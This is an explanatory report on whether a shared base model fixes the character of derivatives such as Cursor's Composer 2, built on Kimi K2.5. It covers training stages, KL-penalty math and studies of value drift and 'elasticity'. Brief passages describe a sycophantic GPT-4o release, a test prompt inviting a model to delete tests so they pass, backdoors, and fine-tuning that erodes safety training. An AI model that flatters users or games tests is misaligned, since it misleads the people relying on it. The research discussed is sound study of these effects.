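# How far a shared base model fixes the character of the models built on it

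## Base models, derivatives and the meaning of character

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one fragment after another. Training one from scratch takes more money and hardware than most organisations have, so many start from a model that somebody else has trained. They take its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, and train them further on their own material to produce a derivative. The developer is the organisation that trained and released the original, and the operator is the one that adapts it and uses the result. Some of the original's habits survive the operator's training and others disappear, and it is not obvious in advance which will survive.

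In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, launched a coding model called Composer 2. VentureBeat reported that the announcement didn't say where the model came from. Within hours a developer named Fynn had routed the editor's traffic through a local proxy server and found that an outgoing request named the underlying model as Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot confirmed this on 20 March in a post reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026). It said it was proud to see its model "provide the foundation", and that Cursor had access to it through the hosting firm Fireworks AI under an authorised partnership. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that the Cursor executive Lee Robinson attributed about a quarter of the computing behind the final model to Kimi and the rest to Cursor's own training.

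Robinson's figure suggests that little of the base model's character came with its weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argued the opposite in November, in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The two chairmen wrote that companies can adapt and rename a downloaded model and pass it into other products, each of which carries the original's training and behaviour. Robinson's quarter is a share of computation, not a measure of inherited character, and a very long course of training on code might leave a model's opinions about Taiwan unchanged. The chairmen were making a political case against Chinese models and did not measure inheritance either.

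Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 for its general strength and because it ran efficiently on the company's systems. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares it with two other open models, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5, on their knowledge of programming, their ability to keep track of a file through many edits, and how well they predicted Cursor's private code. Kimi came first only on knowledge, with 83.2% against 79.2% for GLM-5 and 68.9% for DeepSeek, and DeepSeek won the other two tests. None of the three tests measured what the models would refuse, favour or say about politics. The team deliberately ignored benchmarks of agentic coding, where a model works through a task by itself over many steps, reasoning that later training can change those abilities drastically. This suggests that the team expected a base model's knowledge to survive later training and its working habits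 to be overwritten.

### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the network and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. According to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2 on 15 trillion tokens of text, then continued pretraining it on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images to make K2.5.

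Midtraining continues the prediction task of pretraining on a smaller, more carefully selected mixture of data, often with longer documents. K2.5's midtraining used 500 billion tokens and then 200 billion, while the maximum length of a training sequence rose from about 32,000 tokens to about 262,000. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out office work, notes that midtraining also introduces patterns of interaction. A model can therefore pick up some of an assistant's manner before it is formally trained to be one.

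Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example replies written by people or other models until it answers in that form. In preference training, people or AI systems choose between alternative replies, and the developer makes the preferred kind more likely. This often uses a reward model, a second network that learns from those choices to score replies. Reinforcement learning has the model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored well. These three methods make up most of post-training, which is all the training that follows pretraining.

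Low-rank adapters let an operator do any of this while training far fewer numbers. The operator freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. If *W* is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted model uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* is tall and thin and *A* is short and wide. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 16, the operator trains about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in full training.

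Merging needs no new training. A developer subtracts the weights of a common ancestor from those of two derivatives, then adds a fraction of each difference to the ancestor's weights. Distillation trains a student model on a teacher's outputs or token probabilities, which transfers behaviour without copying weights. The House Homeland Security Committee alleges that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models for distillation. If so, some model families have ancestors that comparing weights will not reveal.

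Operators do not have to follow this order, and Cursor returned to an early stage. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the team resumed pretraining Kimi K2.5 on a mixture of mostly code, added a short round of SFT on coding tasks, and then ran reinforcement learning on all of the weights. Besides working code, the team rewarded coding style and communication, and it penalised habits such as writing a to-do list and then not finishing it. When the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, the team thought this called for an extra reward to discourage it. On CursorBench, which Cursor built from its engineers' real sessions, Kimi K2.5 scores 36.0 and Composer 2 scores 61.3.

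### What "base" refers to

Cursor's team calls Kimi K2.5 its base model, and Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*, a summary on the company's website, calls it an open base model. But the *Kimi K2.5* report describes the checkpoint (a saved set of weights) that Moonshot published as "post-trained". The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), an entry in an independent database of how open various models are, records that no base weights could be found. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists a single model.

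Cursor's technical report does not specify which Kimi checkpoint the team used for Composer 2, but Cursor later announced that Composer 2.5 shares an "open-source checkpoint" with it. The only open Kimi checkpoint is the post-trained one, so Composer 2 very probably began as a model that Moonshot had already trained to act as an assistant.

The word "base" is used for two different things. A base model, in the strict sense, has had pretraining but no assistant training. A chat model is a base model that its developer has post-trained to act as an assistant. The starting checkpoint is the exact set of weights an operator begins from, and it can be either a base model or a chat model. An operator who starts from a base model has to build the assistant and inherits only the effects of pretraining. Starting from a chat model provides a finished assistant, including its refusals and tone, and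 whatever the new training doesn't change will remain. The public can only start from the chat model of Kimi K2.5, because the base model isn't available.

A small family tree shows why this matters for tracing a trait.

```
Base model  (developer's pretraining)
|
+-- Chat model  (developer's post-training)
|   |
|   +-- Derivative X  (operator X's training)
|   |
|   +-- Derivative Y  (operator Y's training)
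|
+-- Derivative Z  (operator Z's training)
```

Suppose derivative X praises every business plan a user shows it, however bad. If the habit came from pretraining, Y and Z should tend to show it too. If it came from the developer's post-training, the chat model and Y should have it and Z should not. If operator X introduced it, only X will have it.

Testing X by itself cannot show where a trait came from. If X shares the trait with Y, another party's model built from the same checkpoint, that may suggest operator X didn't introduce it, but it doesn't show which of the developer's two training stages did. Separating those stages requires the base model or a derivative like Z that skipped the chat stage. For Kimi K2.5, nobody outside Moonshot can make that comparison unless the company shares the base weights.

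Real cases are more complicated than the diagram. An operator may have trained a trait away, so its absence from Z does not prove that the base model lacked it. Two operators may also have produced the same trait independently, for instance by training on replies from the same popular chatbot. And Composer 2's lineage is longer than the diagram shows, because Moonshot made K2.5 by continuing to train Kimi K2.

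### What else a derivative inherits

Character is only part of what a derivative inherits from its base model. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) divides the inheritance into five parts. "What it knows" is the knowledge acquired in pretraining. "How it reads" is the tokenizer, the fixed vocabulary that cuts text into tokens. "How it thinks" covers associations, cultural defaults and the distribution of opinions. "What cannot be seen" covers memorised training data, poisoned data and backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger). "Whose it is" refers to the licence. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence, for example, requires the name of any distributed derivative to begin with "Llama".

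The tokenizer is the clearest case, and the only one of the five that Câmara measured. He ran 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, in 31 languages, through seven tokenizers. A language's premium is the number of tokens its version needs divided by the number the English version needs. For Amharic, the premium is 3.8 with Qwen 2.5's tokenizer and 7.7 with DeepSeek-V3's. For Hindi, Qwen 2.5's is the higher, at 5.2 against 3.0. Commercial services charge by the token, so a company that works in Amharic and builds on DeepSeek-V3 rather than Qwen 2.5 takes on a cost that its own fine-tuning will not remove. Removing it would require replacing the tokenizer and retraining the model's input layer.

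Câmara relies for the other four on earlier work, mostly from 2021 to 2024, and on a general premise that fine-tuning changes little of what the weights contain. That premise suits the derivatives he has in mind, which are made with a modest amount of local data, much better than it suits Composer 2. Câmara writes that fine-tuning does not reliably add knowledge, yet Cursor's team found that further pretraining on code reliably improved results on its knowledge benchmarks. The amount and kind of later training evidently matter, and a rule drawn from light fine-tuning may fail for an operator who uses three times the computing that went into the original. Câmara declares a conflict of interest, having founded a company that builds an alternative to such models.

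"How it thinks" is the item closest to character, but the paper has no test of it that compares a base model with its derivatives, so its inheritance remains a hypothesis. Derivatives certainly inherit the tokenizer, but this is no evidence that they inherit opinions, because the tokenizer persists for a mechanical reason that does not apply to opinions.

### The kinds of trait that make up character

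Character here means a model's relatively stable tendencies in values, manner, refusals and conduct, as distinct from its knowledge and skill. A model can also play many characters on request, called personas. Its trainers make one persona, the Assistant, the default, and a derivative's character is mostly how its Assistant behaves.

The word covers several things that need not travel together, and each calls for its own sort of test.

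| Kind of trait | What it covers | A question that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Value leanings | Which considerations win when they conflict | "My colleague pads her expenses to pay for her son's medicine. Should I report her?" |
| Decision biases | Regular tilts in choice that the facts do not justify | "Which of these two applicants should I hire?", asked again with the order reversed |
| Refusals | What the model declines to help with | "How do I pick the lock on my own front door?" |
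| Political positions | The side it takes, or avoids taking, on contested public questions | "What is the political status of Taiwan?" |
| Tone | Warmth, length, formality, flattery | "Why won't this code compile?", read for manner and not for the answer |
| Conduct under pressure | What it does when the honest course gets in the way of the goal | "Get these tests to pass before the demo, I don't care how", with the power to delete the tests |

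A single question, asked once, is a poor test of any of these models. Willison (2024) reported early experiments by Leonard Lin with Qwen 2, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A question about Taiwan's political status produced the answer that Taiwan had never been a country, but a simple request to tell Lin about Taiwan produced a description of the island as self-governed since 1949. The model also refused the same questions far less often in Chinese than in English. A tester who tried only one wording would have been confident and wrong about the model. Showing that a derivative has inherited a position requires testing both it and the original with the same set of many wordings, preferably in more than one language.

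The tester also has to know whether a response comes from the model or from the software around it. Many products add filters, and a refusal may come from one of those. When Cursor scored rival systems on a coding benchmark, OpenAI's safety filters blocked five tasks for GPT-5.4 and three for GPT-5.3 Codex, and Cursor counted each as a failure. An operator who downloads an open model's weights does not get the filters that its developer runs on its own service, so the two products may behave differently even when the weights are the same. A tester could mistake that difference for a change in the model's character.

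Composer 2's training targeted only some of these traits. The rewards for communication relate to tone. Cursor's additional evaluations covered conduct in coding sessions: how the model handles ambiguous requests, follows instructions, copes with interruptions and refrains from editing code when the user has only asked a question. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* contains no test of political positions or value leanings, before or after training. That omission is reasonable for a coding tool, but it leaves open whether Composer 2 retains Kimi's answers on such matters.

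### How concentrated derivation is

Câmara opens by claiming that most language models deployed outside the United States and China descend from a few pretrained families, but he gives no count. There is no obvious source for one, because nobody registers derivatives. The closest substitute is Hugging Face's download record. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyses that record from June 2020 to August 2025, covering 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads.

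Downloads have become less concentrated over the long term. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for between 40% and 60% of them. Longpre and colleagues also credited each adapted model's downloads to the developer of the model it was built on, which is the fairer way to measure families. Counted this way, the share of developers outside the top twenty has risen from about 20% to more than half. A new cluster may be forming, however. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese models accounted for 17.1% of downloads and American models for 15.8%, with DeepSeek's own account at 9.6% and Qwen's at 4.6%. The account with the largest share, 16.4%, was lmstudio-community, which repackages other people's models.

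Two of the ten most downloaded models of that year were compressed copies of the "Instruct" (chat) versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. This is consistent with people choosing finished assistants more often than raw base models, although download counts do not show whether anyone trained the models further.

These figures are more than a year old and mix language models with image generators, which make up a good part of the list. They also exclude models with fewer than 200 downloads, which account for only 2.4% of downloads but more than half of the models on the site, presumably including a great many small derivatives. Human annotators traced ancestry only for the 2,875 most popular models, so a family could have thousands of obscure descendants and barely appear in the figures.

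The larger gap is the models that never appear on Hugging Face. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported that Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's owner Anysphere had been using Chinese open models for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a summary of the congressional report, says that Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen for customer support and that one assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. A download count would include such a model at most once. Composer 2 might not be counted at all, since Cursor accessed Kimi through a hosting company. Cursor's users learned of the connection because one of them looked at the network traffic.

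## The view that pretraining sets the character of every derivative

Pretraining supplies nearly all the text that a language model learns from. Moonshot trained the network that became Kimi K2.5 on about 30 trillion tokens, while an operator's set of example replies may contain fewer than a million. People who think pretraining decides a model's character begin with this difference in scale. They hold that pretraining gives the network a disposition, which later training only adjusts. If they are right, two operators who give identical training to different base models should end up with models that differ in character.

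Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) take this position in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They found that reward models built on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama kept different value leanings even after identical preference training. They conclude that choosing a base model means choosing values as well as performance, and that safety work needs to start in pretraining.

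The larger scale of pretraining proves little by itself. Later training makes the final changes to the weights, and operators often repeat their examples many times. Some operators also do a lot of further training, as Cursor did for Composer 2. Supporters of the view still need to explain why the effects of early training should outlast those of later training.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

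Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment, the training that turns it into an assistant, teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people.

To test this, they fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompts and replies, about 750,000 tokens in all, without reinforcement learning. Crowd workers then compared the replies of the resulting model, LIMA, with those of other assistants on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's reply equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and DaVinci003's, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size that the team had fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

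Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 training examples showed the assistant turning down a harmful or toxic request. Yet LIMA replied safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, though to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. The base model might have replied safely to some of those prompts anyway. But if 13 examples can instill much of a refusal habit, refusal behavior takes little data to change. The paper's hypothesis attributes a model's knowledge to pretraining and its manner to later training. Most of what this report calls character is closer to manner, so the hypothesis only weakly supports the idea that pretraining fixes a derivative's character.

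Later researchers mostly tested the hypothesis's claim about capabilities. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples and called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". Formatting errors largely stopped falling after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling, and accuracy rose as a power law in the number of examples. They also found that preference judgements can favour a model that is worse at maths. A Llama 3 8B model trained on LIMA's data solved 14.7% of a set of grade-school maths problems, against 46.5% for one trained on 1,000 maths examples, yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers 84.4% of the time.

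Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to isolate the superficial part of alignment by adapting only the network's last step, which turns its internal activations into a score for each token. This mostly changed how replies opened and were organised. An opening such as "To find", for instance, led the model into a step-by-step answer. Adapting the last step alone was not enough for reasoning tasks.

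*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful restatement of the hypothesis. It defines a task's complexity, at a given score, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score. The hypothesis is then that a pretrained model's weights make the necessary program very short for many hard tasks. On the same maths problems, the base models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% unaided, and a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. Reaching the best possible score could take a far longer program. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, needed programs of about 6.2 gigabytes before its score levelled off. After the developers' post-training, lengthening the program beyond 10,000 bits hardly improved the score, though the post-training data had included practice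 examples for this benchmark.

The evidence therefore supports the hypothesis that bringing out an ability takes little information, but it weighs against the stronger claim that post-training teaches only style. Neither group measured values or political positions, and a short program that can bring out an ability might also be able to change a model's manner.

### What a reward does to a starting difference

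The mathematics of reinforcement learning offers a more exact argument. If a trainer only maximises the score from a reward model, the network may find replies that exploit the reward model's errors. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that trainers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, often the one produced by supervised fine-tuning.

Take one prompt. Let p_start(y) be the probability that the starting model gives reply y, p(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward. With the starting model as the reference, the trainer tries to maximise

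```
sum of p(y)·r(y)  −  β · sum of p(y)·log( p(y) / p_start(y) )
```

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. The number β sets the price of moving. (Christian and colleagues use β for the inverse of this number.)

*Learning When to Think* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best p(y). The probabilities must sum to one, so add a term λ·(sum of p(y) − 1) and set the derivative with respect to each p(y) to zero:

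```
r(y) − β·( log p(y) − log p_start(y) + 1 ) + λ = 0
```

Solving for p(y) gives

```
p(y) = p_start(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z
```

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Now take two replies, A and B, and divide one probability by the other. Z cancels, and taking logarithms leaves

```
log( p(A)/p(B) ) = log( p_start(A)/p_start(B) ) + ( r(A) − r(B) )/β
```

Training changes the log-odds of A against B by an amount that depends on the reward and on β but not on the starting model. If two starting models are trained with the same reward and the same β, their log-odds shift by the same amount, so the gap between them stays the same. Further rounds of training, each with a penalty for moving away from the previous round's model, add more terms but don't remove the starting model's log-odds.

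Suppose A and B are the only possible replies, and two models start out giving A with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, which are odds of 1.5 and 0.25. A reward that multiplies the odds of A by 4 raises them to 6 and 1. A reward difference of 5β multiplies the starting odds by about 148, raising them to about 222 and 37.

| | First model, probability of A | Second model, probability of A | Gap in probability | Gap in log-odds |
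|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.79 |
| Reward worth a factor of 4 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.79 |
| Reward worth a factor of 148 | 0.996 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 1.79 |

After the stronger training, a tester who asked each model the question twenty times would probably see no difference. Over a million conversations, though, the first model would give reply B about 4,500 times and the second about 26,300 times, which matters if B is dangerous.

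When β is small, the difference can appear too rarely to notice. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) covers the common case where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the reward multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). This factor is 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. At 0.1, the two models in the example would give the wrong answer about 3 and 18 times in 100,000.

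The formula best supports the pretraining view when A and B earn the same reward, because their starting odds then carry over unchanged. A reward for working code doesn't favour either of two answers about Taiwan, so according to the formula the model should keep whatever leaning it had. But the formula is idealised, because it assumes that training can set the probabilities for each prompt separately. In a real network all prompts share the same weights, so training on code can change answers about something else.

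However, pretraining does not appear in the derivation. The quantity p_start belongs to the starting checkpoint, and if that is a chat model, the formula preserves the developer's assistant training as faithfully as anything learned earlier. Composer 2 very probably began as Moonshot's chat model, in which case the effects of both pretraining and Moonshot's assistant training would carry over.

The result also depends on both models receiving the same reward. Christian and colleagues point out that, under mild conditions, any model can count as the reward-trained version of any other, given a suitable reward. An operator who knows about the gap in the example can close it by giving the second model a reward that adds a factor of six.

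### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion, but trainers often stop sooner. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses the path to that endpoint in a simplified setting where replies are either good or bad. In this setting, the penalty pulls the log-odds back toward the reference model's value at a rate equal to β times the distance already moved. Early in training that distance is small, so the penalty has little effect and the reward's effect dominates.

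*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself drives a model toward a few outcomes. The penalty only counteracts this, and trainers have to tune it carefully. Without it, the best strategy is to give the highest-scoring reply every time, whatever the model did before.

The gap between the two models, which was permanent under the penalty, almost disappears in a small calculation without it. Each model has one adjustable score for A and one for B, and is trained by ordinary policy gradient, the basic method of reinforcement learning. Each small step raises the log-odds of A in proportion to p(A)·p(B), so the steps shrink as A approaches certainty, and the model that started behind catches up. The odds initially differ by a factor of six, but by the time the leading model reaches 100 to 1, the other is at about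 92 to 1.

Some trainers also use a penalty that doesn't do what they intend. Computing the KL divergence exactly would mean summing over every possible reply, so training software estimates it from samples. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) examined four ways of estimating it and found that only one gives an unbiased gradient. The version popularised by GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, does not optimise the intended objective. Another contributes nothing to the gradient on average, so training with it should behave like training with no penalty. When the team used it to train Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems, training became unstable at several penalty strengths.

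Sampling can instead preserve starting differences. Shah and colleagues drew five replies per problem. A reply that a model gives once in 10,000 attempts will appear in about one in 2,000 groups of five, and the trainer can't reward it in the rest.

Basic supervised fine-tuning has no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the mathematical argument from reward training doesn't support the pretraining view here. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the example replies, and if it ran to its optimum, the model would reproduce their distribution on those prompts regardless of where it started. Differences between starting models survive because the training is short or because the examples don't cover the behaviour in question.

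### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer an argument that does cover supervised fine-tuning, comparing a fine-tuned model to a stretched spring. They use "elasticity" for the model's tendency to return to the behaviour formed in pretraining, and divide it into resistance (a pretrained model is hard to change) and rebound (the more that training has changed a model, the faster it reverts).

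Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a method of compressing text. A token to which the model assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a 50% token takes one bit and a 1% token takes nearly seven. Better prediction therefore means better compression. They imagine one model compressing a huge pretraining dataset, a much smaller alignment dataset and a little new data. They argue that as the new data grows, compression of the alignment data deteriorates faster than compression of the pretraining data, by a factor proportional to the ratio of their sizes. That ratio is 40 million for Kimi's 30 trillion pretraining tokens and LIMA's 750,000 alignment tokens. The pretraining data acts like the stiffer of two springs joined end to end, which stretches less under the same force.

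Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem assumes a particular heavy-tailed distribution of probabilities in each dataset. It also describes a model trained on all three datasets together, whereas an operator usually trains on the new data alone, which does not weight the old datasets by size. The paper also treats a rise in the normalised compression rate as deterioration, but it defines that rate as a constant minus the ordinary rate, so a rise is an improvement. The spring law is therefore better treated as a hypothesis than as a proven result, and the case for it rests on the experiments.

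To test resistance, the team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on successive thirds of a dataset, saved a checkpoint after each third, and collected each checkpoint's replies to new prompts. They then trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' replies (forward) and later checkpoints on earlier ones' replies (backward). Training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons. For Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the first backward step had a loss of 0.159, compared with 0.202 for the forward step. Ten of the 27 differences were below 0.01, and the team gave no margins of error for them.

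A lower loss does not necessarily show a pull, because loss also depends on how predictable the target text is. If the earlier checkpoint wrote plainer or more repetitive replies, almost any model would have a lower loss on them. Subtracting each checkpoint's loss on its own replies would have helped to separate the two explanations. The backward steps also led only to a less fine-tuned model, never to the base model.

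In the rebound experiments, which used larger changes, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either favourable film reviews or safe replies to users, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models with more positive training scored higher at first, but their scores dropped faster after a small amount of negative training and ended up lower. The drop then levelled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger Qwen models (tested from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more data (tested from 2 to 3 trillion tokens). On the film reviews, the team found the same general pattern when the negative training came first.

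The second round of training taught the opposite of the first, so the scores would have fallen even if the models had no tendency to return to their pretrained behaviour. Such a tendency alone would also not explain why the models trained on the largest number of favourable reviews finished lowest, because it should bring them all to the same score. Training on thousands of favourable reviews might instead have taught a model how to write reviews in general, which would help it learn to write unfavourable ones faster. The trend with pretraining volume is better evidence for elasticity, although a model with more pretraining may simply learn any new material faster.

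### Later tests of the return to pretraining

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) repeated the rebound experiments on newer base models, with 8,192 examples in each stage. However long the first stage had lasted, safe models became unsafe again within a few steps of training on unsafe examples, and models trained to give harmful advice recovered within a few steps of training on good advice.

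The team also ran a fairer test, in which the second stage of training was unrelated to safety. They first taught models to handle harmful requests safely, using four sets of replies that ranged from one fixed refusal sentence to answers rewritten in ten styles. Then they trained the models on ordinary instructions from Alpaca. Safety still declined, and it declined faster in the models that had learned from the narrower sets. This looks more like a genuine rebound, because nothing in the second stage asked for unsafe replies. But every model had been given a warm-up on Alpaca before the experiment, so some of the decline may have been a return to the warm-up behavior rather than to pretraining.

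Huang and colleagues explain rebound by how concentrated the model's current distribution of replies is, and their equations don't include the size of the pretraining dataset. They also found that models don't fully revert. In one run with Gemma 2 2B, the typical per-token probability of the safe replies from the first stage was about 25% before safety training. It was 35% in a checkpoint that had been through 1,024 steps of safety training and whose safety score had since returned to the original level. Such models also relearned the safe behaviour faster. The team considers this compatible with elasticity, but says a pull toward pretraining can't explain it alone. Their theory covers supervised fine-tuning on limited data, and they don't know whether it holds at industrial scale.

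Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, directly measured how far fine-tuned chat models were from their pretrained versions. They fine-tuned two chat models on different selections of 3,000 harmless examples from Dolly, a public set of instructions. The examples that would change the weights most moved the model closest to its pretrained version. After training on these examples, Qwen 2.5 7B had a KL divergence of 0.14 from the pretrained model and 0.25 from the original chat model. After training on examples that would change the weights moderately, the divergences were 0.18 and 0.17. The success rate of attacks on its safety training rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with the first set and to 5.8% with the second.

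The most direct evidence of movement toward pretraining also has a mundane explanation. Bach and colleagues found that the high-impact examples tended to be tasks with very short answers, which clash with a chat model's wordy style. Training a model to be terse could bring it closer to its pretrained version even if it had no tendency to return to it. They also looked for updates that pointed back toward the pretrained weights, and found modest correlations in the final layer (0.18 to 0.41) and none in the middle layers.

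Even a strong pull toward pretraining would not always undo a developer's safety work. Huang and colleagues left Qwen3-8B-Base out of their safety tests because the released checkpoint already had safety alignment. A derivative that drifted back toward that model would also move toward its refusals.

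## The view that whoever trains last sets the character

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that it had tuned on users' thumbs-up ratings. The new version flattered people and encouraged bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. In *An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture from his course on post-training, Lambert uses the episode as an example of a personality that went too far. He says developers now engineer personality deliberately by applying ordinary post-training methods to the language a model uses, for instance by removing stock phrases such as "Certainly" from the training data.

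The practical case for this view is that the traits users notice, such as tone, flattery and refusals, are fairly easy to measure, and an operator can train on whatever it can measure. If an inherited habit annoys customers, the operator will find and remove it. This may not take much data, since LIMA seems to have learned much of its refusal habit from 13 examples. Pretraining would then decide a trait only when nobody who trains the model later cares about it.

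If whoever trains a model last sets its character, two operators who train the same base model differently should get different characters. The same post-training data and methods should also produce similar characters from different base models.

### When a model's stances change

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four base models through post-training to see when their opinions changed. They used Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. The test had 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. Each saved checkpoint answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and the team averaged these probabilities into a stance profile.

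Drift magnitude is the change in the average probability of one stance between two checkpoints. Drift time is the fraction of a stage's training steps that pass before that probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of its eventual peak or low point. When the team fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points (a drift magnitude of 0.38) and had nearly peaked after 9% of the training (a drift time of 0.09).

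The choice of data mattered a great deal. The same Llama, fine-tuned on Alpaca's synthetic instructions, became no more neutral on immigration (0.01) but somewhat more supportive (0.15). Neither dataset was meant to teach opinions. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat's neutrality came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides, so an operator can give a model another developer's manner without noticing.

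Preference training came next, with two popular public datasets and three algorithms. PPO is a form of reinforcement learning that uses a reward model and a KL penalty. DPO (direct preference optimisation) learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected replies, and SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the reference model. On abortion no stance moved by more than 0.13, but on climate change PPO raised support by 0.20 and SimPO by 0.27, which is more than Alpaca's effect on immigration. Bhatia and colleagues' conclusion that this stage caused "minimal to no value drift" is a little too strong for these figures.

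The team suspected that preference training did little because the preferred and rejected replies usually took the same side. They tested this by generating opposing replies to 9,453 prompts and training the models to prefer one side. DPO then raised the Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53 when support was the preferred side, but moved the model only partway toward opposition when opposition was preferred. PPO had little effect in either direction, though the effect grew when the team lowered the penalty β. Training last is therefore not enough to set a model's stances, and an operator whose preference data pairs replies that take the same side will mostly keep the stances of whoever did the fine-tuning.

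### Refusals that rise and then fall

Preference training can change a model's refusals substantially, even with ordinary data. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels tested successive checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes its training data as well as its weights. They asked questions that each set two values against each other, and ranked the values by how often the model's replies favoured them. Safety-related values rose in the ranking during supervised fine-tuning and fell again during DPO, a form of preference training.

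Most of the fall came from the model refusing less often. The apparent shift across dozens of values may therefore be a shift in a single habit. Sun and colleagues could also predict much of the change without training anything, by measuring how the preferred replies differed from the rejected ones inside the model. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741 (1 would mean an identical order). This fits Bhatia and colleagues' explanation, because the preferred replies evidently did differ from the rejected ones in how often they complied.

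Ai2 had seen the same rise and fall on a different base model. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of assistants that Ai2 built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 94.4 on Ai2's safety tests after supervised fine-tuning, 89.0 after DPO and 88.3 after final reinforcement learning. The 8-billion-parameter version went from 93.1 to 87.2 to 85.5. Olmo and Tülu have different pretraining, so the similarity between them points to Ai2's post-training recipe as the cause.

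### Overwriting an existing leaning

An operator who starts from a chat model inherits leanings from an earlier trainer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested how easily a second trainer can remove them. They took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers, then fine-tuned eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B on different mixtures of those answers. Among the answers that matched either party's majority, the share matching the Democrats' ranged from 0 to 99% across the versions.

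A second round of supervised fine-tuning brought all eleven versions to an even split when the new data was between 40% and 60% Democratic. DPO removed less of the old leaning, and a balanced dataset left each model close to where it had started. Correcting an extreme model with DPO took a clear majority of examples from the other side.

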